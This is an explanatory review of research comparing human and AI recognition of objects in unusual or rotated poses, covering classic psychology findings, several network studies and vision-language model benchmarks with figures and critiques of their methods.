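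### Stored views or descriptions of parts?

Psychologists have proposed two main accounts of how people recognise objects despite changes in rotation and viewpoint. In the stored-view account, people remember particular views of an object and match what they see to the nearest one. Matching takes more work when the two views are further apart. In the part-based account, people remember an object's parts and how they are connected. A mug might be remembered as a cylinder with a curved handle on its side, and this description fits from any direction that shows both parts.

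The steady rise in naming time with tilt fits the stored-view account, but extra stored views cannot fully explain why practice helps. Practising at new angles could give people more views to match. However, Jolicoeur and Milliken (1989) found an equal benefit for objects that people had practised naming only upright, and so had no tilted views of to store, provided that these were mixed with tilted ones.

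The main evidence for the part-based account comes from rotation in depth. In 1993, Biederman and Gerhardstein reported that people could recognise familiar objects from new directions with little or no loss of speed or accuracy. They also tested invented objects resembling bent paper clips, which are very hard to recognise from a new direction, and found that the angle made almost no difference once each object had one distinctive part added. The account predicts difficulty when a rotation hides or reveals parts, but people are also slower when an object is tilted in the picture plane, which hides nothing. Supporters can answer that the description of an object includes relations between its parts, such as "on top of", which change when the object is upside down.

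A simple version of the stored-view account also conflicts with some evidence. In *The roles of symmetry and elongation in developing reference frames* (2024), people saw new objects equally often at every angle, but they did best at an orientation determined by the object's shape and worse the further the object was turned from it. If recognition depended only on how often people had seen each view, every angle should have been equally easy.

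*Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* (Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow, 2023) describes a consensus that neither account is sufficient alone and that the effect of viewpoint depends on the task and the pictures. For example, tilt slows people considerably when they check a drawing against the name "collie", but has little effect when the name is "dog". People may therefore lose more accuracy on rotated objects in a test with many similar classes than in one with a few very different ones.

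### Brief views on plain and natural backgrounds

Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree*, measured accuracy instead of naming time. They made images from computer models of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, with about 16 models per category. They varied the objects' position, size, rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth, using four levels of variation. At the lowest level, position and size changed by no more than 1% and each rotation by no more than 1 degree. At the highest, the limits were 60% and 90 degrees. The backgrounds were plain grey or randomly chosen natural scenes.

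In the main experiments, people saw an image for 25 milliseconds, then a blank screen for another 25, then a mask. They pressed one of four keys to name the category, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. 89 people took part across all ten experiments.

On plain backgrounds, average accuracy stayed above 90% even at the highest level of variation. When the objects varied in everything except rotation in depth, accuracy was about 95% at every level. On natural backgrounds, accuracy fell substantially as the variation increased. At the highest level, people scored about 20 points higher without rotation in depth than with it. Rotation in depth reduced accuracy most, followed by changes in size, rotation in the picture plane and changes in position.

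Five people also saw images for only 12.5 milliseconds, with little further loss of accuracy. Viewing time could still matter, because the study did not test unlimited viewing. The scenes were unrelated to the objects, which probably hindered recognition more than an ordinary room would.

The researchers then tested AlexNet and a 19-layer network from 2014 on the images with natural backgrounds. Both networks were more accurate than people, and changes that were harder for people were generally harder for the networks too. The networks' patterns of accuracy became less like people's as the variation increased, but the networks differed from people only slightly more than people differed from each other.

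The comparison favoured the networks because each had a new classifier trained on 1,200 images that varied in the same ways and by the same amounts as the test images, while people had only 40 practice trials. Each category had so few 3D models that the training and test images must often have shown the same object at different angles. The networks' high scores therefore show that their features could separate four categories after suitable training, but not that the networks could recognise objects in poses missing from their training.

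In an earlier version of the paper, Kheradpisheh and colleagues argued that the difficulty of rotation in depth means people mainly match two-dimensional templates, which is a form of the stored-view account. The published abstract does not include this argument. The results do not settle which account is right, because the part-based account also predicts that rotation in depth is hard when the rotation hides parts.

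### What people should lose on unusual poses

When people have time, most unusual poses should reduce their accuracy only a little, though they will answer more slowly. Kallmayer and colleagues tipped 100 computer models of everyday objects forwards or backwards in steps of 60 degrees. People read a name and decided whether the object matched it, with no limit on viewing time. Averaged over all angles, they were right 95% of the time for colour images and 90% for grey ones. These scores are generous, because guessing would give 50% and the wrong names came from very different categories, such as "chair" for a car.

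When people need extra time to recognise a tilted object, a mask should cause some errors, because it can interrupt them before they finish. Several experiments found that tilt had little effect on how quickly people named letters, but when Jolicoeur and Landau (1984) followed each letter or digit with a mask, errors rose steadily with the angle. Lawson and Jolicoeur (1998), in *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures*, found that tilt also made briefly shown pictures harder to recognise. Practice did not reduce this effect, which was larger when the possible answers looked alike.

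Clutter should further reduce accuracy at odd viewpoints, as it did for Kheradpisheh and colleagues, but a suitable background may help. Kallmayer and colleagues placed objects in front of scenes and found that an odd viewpoint reduced accuracy less when the scene fitted the object, such as a kitchen for a cup.

Human accuracy also depends on which poses are tested. An upside-down chair still shows its seat and legs, so people with enough time should rarely fail to name it. They could be substantially less accurate on a test with many end-on views, even with unlimited viewing time, especially if shading and other depth cues are weak.

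## Do people outperform models on objects in unusual poses?

The first large tests of objects in unusual poses included only image classifiers, and researchers judged by eye whether a person would recognise the objects. A later study showed people and models the same images, and people with unlimited time made almost no errors. Most models did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but one family of vision-language models nearly matched people.

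### Early tests without people

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found on or near roads, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain grey background. From ordinary viewpoints, the network Inception-v3 named 83% of the pictures correctly. It scored 77% on ImageNet photographs, so the pictures' artificial look was not a serious problem. When the team gave each object random angles, positions and distances, the network was right only 3% of the time for the median object.

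The paper found that networks misclassify 97% of poses, but that figure reflects more than rotation. Most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera, so small size must explain some of the failures. A second test isolates rotation better, because it started with poses the network had recognised and changed one setting at a time at random. Tipping the object forwards or backwards typically made the network fail 83% of the time, and turning it around its vertical axis 69%. A change of only 8 degrees could be enough to cause a failure.

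Extra training helped only with familiar objects. Adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's ImageNet training cut its error rate on random poses of those objects from almost 100% to 7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, its error rate was still 89%. Similarly, practice with tilted drawings did not make Jolicoeur's students faster at naming new ones.

Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the misclassified pictures as recognisable to people, but they did not test this on anyone. They also call naming an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task, presumably because some views show too little of the object.

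*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on rendered images of 17 objects, including a cannon, a jeep and a rocking chair. Abbas and Deny turned each object around one axis at a time, against a plain grey background or a scene that suited the object, and kept the objects' size fixed in their main experiment. Every network did worse when the objects were more than 10 degrees from upright. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 points, with an average drop of 29.5. All the networks did worst when an object was turned 90 degrees in depth.

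Networks trained on very large datasets had the smallest drops. The best was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had trained on 300 million images in addition to ImageNet. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did well but did not beat it, so the number of images was not the only factor. One likely reason is that Noisy Student's training included tilted copies of its images, while SWAG's did not.

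Even the best networks had trouble when objects were changed in several ways at once. With rotation around all three axes and a change of size, Noisy Student's accuracy was about 75%. For most networks, multiplying the accuracies for two separate changes gave a good prediction of accuracy when both were combined. For example, a network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 90% of resized ones should be right on about 72% of objects with both changes. If this rule extends to further changes, five changes that each leave 90% accuracy would together leave 59%.

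The drops were much smaller on pictures of real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from a collection that people made by walking around everyday objects with a camera. On average, the networks scored 5.2 points lower on these than on ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. But the collection probably contains few very unusual poses, because someone walking around a bench never sees it from below or upside down.

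The researchers looked through Noisy Student's errors to judge how people would compare. They thought a person would also misidentify a hammerhead shark with its head out of sight, and that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car. But they did not expect anyone to mistake a cannon for a harp, as the network had. Without a proper human test, they could not tell how many errors came from images that showed too little to identify the object, so they planned one.

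### People and models on the same images

Abbas and Deny also co-wrote *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka et al., 2024), which used 51 new objects, all from ImageNet classes. Each object had a clear upright position and looked different from different sides. The team rendered 180 random rotations of each object without a background and ran the network Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 on them. For each object, they kept one upright picture, one rotated picture that the network had named correctly, and one that it had misnamed. The network named all 180 rotations of six objects correctly, so those six had no misnamed picture and the final set had 147 images instead of 153.

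The test was a two-alternative forced choice between the correct name and a wrong one. If the network had misnamed the image, the wrong option was the network's answer. Otherwise, it was usually the network's second guess.

The observers were 24 students in Finland. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. Flickering coloured noise then masked the image for half a second, after which they chose between the two names with no time limit. Each person saw 49 objects, each in only one pose. Afterwards they repeated the test with the same images, but the image and both names stayed on the screen until they answered. They took two seconds on average to answer in this second test.

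The team ran the same test on five image networks and seven vision-language models. For an image network, they counted the class with the higher score of the two as its choice. They gave most of the vision-language models the image with a short multiple-choice question. They left out EfficientNet because they had used it to choose the images.

| Observer | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
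|---|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 | −0.9 |
| People, 150 ms and mask | 98.0 | 88.4 | 9.6 |
| People, 40 ms and mask | 90.2 | 69.8 | 20.4 |
| Average of five image networks | 99.6 | 67.1 | 32.5 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 | 15.2 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 | 14.0 |
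| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 | 31.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

People with unlimited time showed no measurable drop in accuracy. Their scores in the table come from 12 of the observers, who made about four errors on 204 upright images and four on 384 rotated ones. Some of them said they had misunderstood a name or pressed the wrong key. The published statistical test implies a margin of error of about 2.5 points for the drop, so rotation could have lowered people's accuracy by up to 1.6 points.

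The networks' scores overstate how many objects they recognise, because guessing alone gives 50%. If an observer recognises a share *k* of the images and guesses on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 67.1% corresponds to recognising only 34% of the rotated objects, while 98.9% corresponds to 98%. These figures are rough, since a network that confuses two classes does not guess between them at random.

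### What people lose in a brief view

With 40 milliseconds of viewing time, people and the networks scored about the same on rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that recognising an unusual pose requires extra processing, which the mask interrupts. This fits with Jolicoeur's finding that people take longer to name tilted drawings, and with Mayo and colleagues' finding that some photographs have long minimum viewing times.

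People who saw the images briefly matched the networks only on rotated objects. Seeing an image for just 40 milliseconds also made people less accurate on upright objects, so rotation lowered their accuracy by 20 points, compared with more than 32 for the networks. At 150 milliseconds, people were as accurate on upright objects as they were with unlimited time, but still lost almost 10 points on rotated ones.

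Ollikka and colleagues suggest several reasons why extra time might help people. Visual information is noisy and arrives in the brain at different speeds, so a longer look may provide more of it. After a short look, the mask may also cut off the signals returning from later visual areas, which seem to begin after about 80 milliseconds. With more than about 150 milliseconds, other parts of the brain can become involved, and the eyes can move to examine one part of the object after another. The improvement from 40 to 150 milliseconds probably comes too early for this last explanation, but eye movements could account for some of the improvement after that. The experiment cannot distinguish between the first two explanations.

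*Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks* (Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen people and a set of networks on pictures of 176 objects rotated in depth. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. Even with this brief view, they were more accurate than the networks throughout, although both did worse on side views and worse still on views from above or below.

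Kheradpisheh and colleagues had found the opposite in a brief test, but they had trained their networks' classifiers on similar images. The networks that Al-Tahan and colleagues tested seem to have had no such training.

### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Two observers with equal accuracy may get quite different images wrong. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) therefore argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that a good model of human vision should also predict which individual images people get wrong. Error consistency measures the extent to which two observers fail on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

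Let *c*ₒ be the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the expected share would be

cₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. Error consistency is then

κ = (cₒ − cₑ)/(1 − cₑ).

Suppose two observers each name 70 out of 100 images correctly. Both are right on 60 images, both are wrong on 20, and only one is right on the other 20. They agree on 80% of the images, but unrelated errors would give 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% agreement. Correcting for this chance agreement gives κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A κ of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 would mean that their errors overlapped no more than chance would predict. The correction matters most at high accuracy, because two observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of images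 even if their errors are unrelated.

Ollikka and colleagues calculated κ for the rotated images, using the five image networks and the 12 people who had seen each image for 40 milliseconds. Each person had seen only a third of these images, so the team combined the people into four groups of three and treated each group as one observer. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than with people's. The reported p-value of 0.0004 overstates the certainty because it treats the pairs being compared as independent, when each network appears in several of them.

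The way the team chose the images also made the networks' errors look more alike. About half of the rotated pictures were ones that EfficientNet had misnamed, and the other networks also did much worse on those than on the rest (54% against 80%). Even if the networks' errors were otherwise unrelated, that gap would produce a κ of about 0.08 between them. It would produce a κ near zero between networks and people, because people did about equally well on both halves. The paper shows average κ values only in a graph, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in κ this explains.

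Al-Tahan and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because nothing in their account suggests that they chose images based on a network's mistakes. They also found that error consistency was high among most of the networks, moderate among people, and low between people and networks. They suggest that networks make similar errors because they often learn from the same images, while every person has seen different things.

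### Overall structure or details?

Ollikka and colleagues examined individual images to find out how people and networks might differ. All the networks chose the wrong option, "matchstick", for a rotated stretcher whose legs look rather like matchsticks. Most people got it right even after seeing it for 40 milliseconds, presumably because the object as a whole looks nothing like a matchstick. The networks recognised a jellyfish, perhaps from the pattern on its body, while people often mistook it for a lampshade, which has a similar shape and colour. The researchers conclude that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details.

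This reading is plausible, but it is based on a few examples that the researchers interpreted after seeing the results. People could also have shown this pattern because the brief exposure gave them too little time to make out fine detail. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need to vary an object's surface texture independently of its structure.

Many of the images that people missed at 40 milliseconds were end-on views, such as a violin or a corkscrew pointing towards the viewer. Lawson and colleagues had found the same weakness with line drawings. In other missed images, the rotation hid a telltale part, such as the face of a watch. These failures fit the idea that people need to see an object's structure, but they would also occur if people relied on whatever parts were visible.

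A recent test without rotated objects suggests that vision-language models still have trouble with overall structure. *GestaltBench* (2026) contains images in which the viewer must combine local cues to see the whole. Two people who answered one 60-question form were right 67% of the time. On the same form, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30% and GPT-5.5 scored 18%. On one of the 12 image types, however, the best model outscored people, 88% to 71%.

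### Did the test favour people?

Ollikka and colleagues chose images with EfficientNet, which could have made the test unfairly hard for similar networks. The best check is to look only at the rotated images that EfficientNet named correctly. People were nearly 100% accurate on these, while the five networks averaged 80% and SWAG, the best of them, scored 82%. People therefore still do better, but the networks' drop shrinks from 32.5 points to about 20.

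Random poses would give somewhat different figures. The experiment gave equal weight to the images EfficientNet named correctly and those it misnamed, but EfficientNet misnames far fewer than half of all rotated objects. If it misnamed 15% to 30% of them, the other networks would score about 72% to 76% on a representative mix, a drop of 23 to 27 points.

Images chosen because a model failed on them can also include many wrong labels, as Guo found on ImageNet-V2. This risk is much lower here because the team knew what each 3D model represented before they rotated it.

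The synthetic images do not seem to have been a major problem for the networks, since all five scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were within 10 degrees of their usual position. Leaving out the background made rotation the only difference between the upright and rotated pictures, but it also removed clues that people and models would have in a real room. The test therefore measures how well they recognise an isolated shape, which may differ from how well they recognise the same object in a photograph.

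A more serious concern is that people had already seen every image and the two names when they took the test with unlimited time. The degrees of freedom in the published statistics suggest that the reported scores come from the group that had first seen the images for 150 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues expect that this earlier glimpse had a negligible effect, because the second test was very easy. The glimpse cannot explain the whole human advantage, since people scored 88.4% on rotated objects when they first saw them, 21 points more than the networks. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise to 98.9% came from having more time and how much from seeing the images again.

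The wrong names also changed with the pose, which probably helped people. For the canoe, the alternative was "speedboat" when it was upright but "hair slide" or "toaster" when it was rotated. For the guitar, it was "banjo" when upright and "plectrum" or "whistle" when rotated. Someone who can make out only a long, hollow object can still reject "toaster". Easier alternatives for the rotated pictures could hide a small drop in human accuracy, and may be why people scored slightly higher on those pictures than on the upright ones. The same names could be especially hard for the networks to reject, because a similar network had scored them higher than the correct answer. Using one wrong name for every pose of an object would have avoided the problem.

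Offering names helps people because they can use them to reconsider the image. A person who first sees a rotated stretcher as an unfamiliar metal frame may recognise it on reading the word "stretcher". An image network can't do this, because it computes its scores for all 1,000 classes before anyone compares the scores for the two names offered. People would probably score lower if they had to name the objects without options. Lawson and colleagues' students had to do this, and they often failed when objects were shown end-on.

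Al-Tahan and colleagues gave their observers only a brief look and used a fixed list of 16 categories, which avoids the problem of changing alternatives. People still did better than the networks, so the wrong names are unlikely to explain the human advantage in both studies. However, Al-Tahan and colleagues published their accuracies only as graphs, so their study does not give a more exact figure for the gap.

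### Why did some vision-language models do so well?

People scored 98.9% on the rotated images, Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 96.6%. The difference between people and Flash is about one of the 96 rotated images. GPT-4o scored much lower, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than the average image network. So a model that can read the question and reply in words isn't necessarily robust to rotation.

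Claude 3 Opus scored below the 50% that guessing would give. The team counted any reply other than the two names as an error, which may partly explain the low score. They left out the few images for which Gemini refused to answer for safety reasons, rather than counting them as errors.

With a different wording of the question, Gemini's accuracy on the 45 images that EfficientNet had misnamed fell from 95% to 91%, a difference of about two images, while GPT-4o's rose from 76% to 78%, a difference of about one. Swapping the order of the names had no effect. The team used a wording that worked well for all the models, which should have helped them slightly.

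Ollikka and colleagues consider several explanations for the high scores. Vision-language models receive the names together with the image, so they may be able to reconsider the image as people do. But SigLIP, which only computes how well each name matches the image, did about as well as GPT-4o. A model can therefore reach 84% without reconsidering the image, though doing so might have helped Gemini score higher.

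Training data could also explain Gemini's results. Abbas and Deny had already found that networks trained on more images were generally more robust, and Gemini may have learned from more pictures of rotated objects than the other models did. It might even have seen these particular objects, since the team took the 3D models from a public website. Google has published too little about Gemini's training for outsiders to check. A test with newly made objects would remove any advantage from having seen the objects before.

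### Tests of newer models

The vision-language models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones. More recent work suggests that such models can often recognise an object from different sides, but few of these studies compare current models with people on naming objects in unusual poses.

The closest comparison with people is *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), which used 51 tests designed by clinicians and psychologists. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched or outscored healthy adults on many object recognition tests, and recognised objects well across different 3D views. But on 16 to 18 of the tests, each model scored so low that a person with the same scores would be considered clinically impaired. Many of these tests involved simple judgements, such as comparing the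 length or direction of lines. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the researcher Tang describes the models as very good with familiar objects but poor at comparing unfamiliar shapes.

Good performance on the 2025 study's view tests doesn't mean that every model can name an object in any pose. The study combined its results across all three models, and many of its tests involved matching pictures instead of choosing between names. These differences may explain why its results seem at odds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.5% on the rotated objects of Ollikka and colleagues.

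Some models still need extra training to cope with rotated pictures. The 2026 thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* found that Gemma-3's descriptions of people and scenes could change when the picture was rotated. Further training on rotated pictures corrected these failures in the thesis's tests. The tests covered people and scenes, so they did not measure how well the model recognises objects such as chairs or cannons.

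Models have made clearer progress in identifying which way an object faces. *VISTA* (2026) tested whether two models could find the front and top of ten household appliances and 58 of their parts from pictures of six sides. GPT-4o identified both directions correctly for 56% of the items and GPT-5.4 for 93%. This is a different task from recognizing the object, since a model can recognize a microwave without being able to identify its front. The test also provided several views at once, while people in the pose experiments saw only one.

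### Recognising an object and judging how far it has turned

Models that can recognise rotated objects may still be unable to estimate how far the objects have turned. The reverse is also possible, since two pictures of an unfamiliar object can show that it has turned without revealing what it is. According to Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson, people do not seem to use mental rotation to name a tilted object. Poor performance at judging angles is therefore weak evidence about recognition.

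In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 vision-language models with pairs of pictures of the same product on a turntable. Their benchmark, OR-Bench, used 73 products. The table shows some of the results for people and for GPT-5.4, the best model overall.

| Task | Guessing (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50 | 97.9 | 100 |
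| Has it turned by less than, exactly or more than 90°? | 33.3 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| Choose the exact angle from nine | 11.1 | 34.6 | 56.5 |

People also found exact angles difficult, but their wrong answers were usually close, such as 30 degrees instead of 45. Three open models that Wang and colleagues examined in more detail nearly always answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees, whatever the true angle. They did so even without any pictures, so the answers evidently came largely from patterns learned from text.

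The models' internal representations contained more information about the angle than their answers showed. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these representations, and it sorted turns into small, medium and large more accurately than the models did. When they gave the recovered information to three models as text, average accuracy across the benchmark's eight tasks rose by 8 to 13 points.

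Rotating the whole picture causes similar trouble. In *RotBench* (2025), leading models could nearly always identify upright photographs as upright, and several could usually identify upside-down ones, but every model had difficulty telling a clockwise quarter turn from a counterclockwise one. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) separates recognizing a rotated picture from predicting how a picture would look upside down. A model may read a rotated word correctly yet fail to work out how an upright word would look when rotated.

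Training on several views of a scene can greatly improve how well networks perceive 3D shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* reports that networks trained on sequences of views, with information about the camera's movement, matched human accuracy at finding the odd one out among pictures of objects. Standard vision models did considerably worse. Alcorn and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that networks would benefit from 3D information, and this result supports that suggestion for matching shapes. It does not show that such training would help networks name familiar objects in unusual poses.
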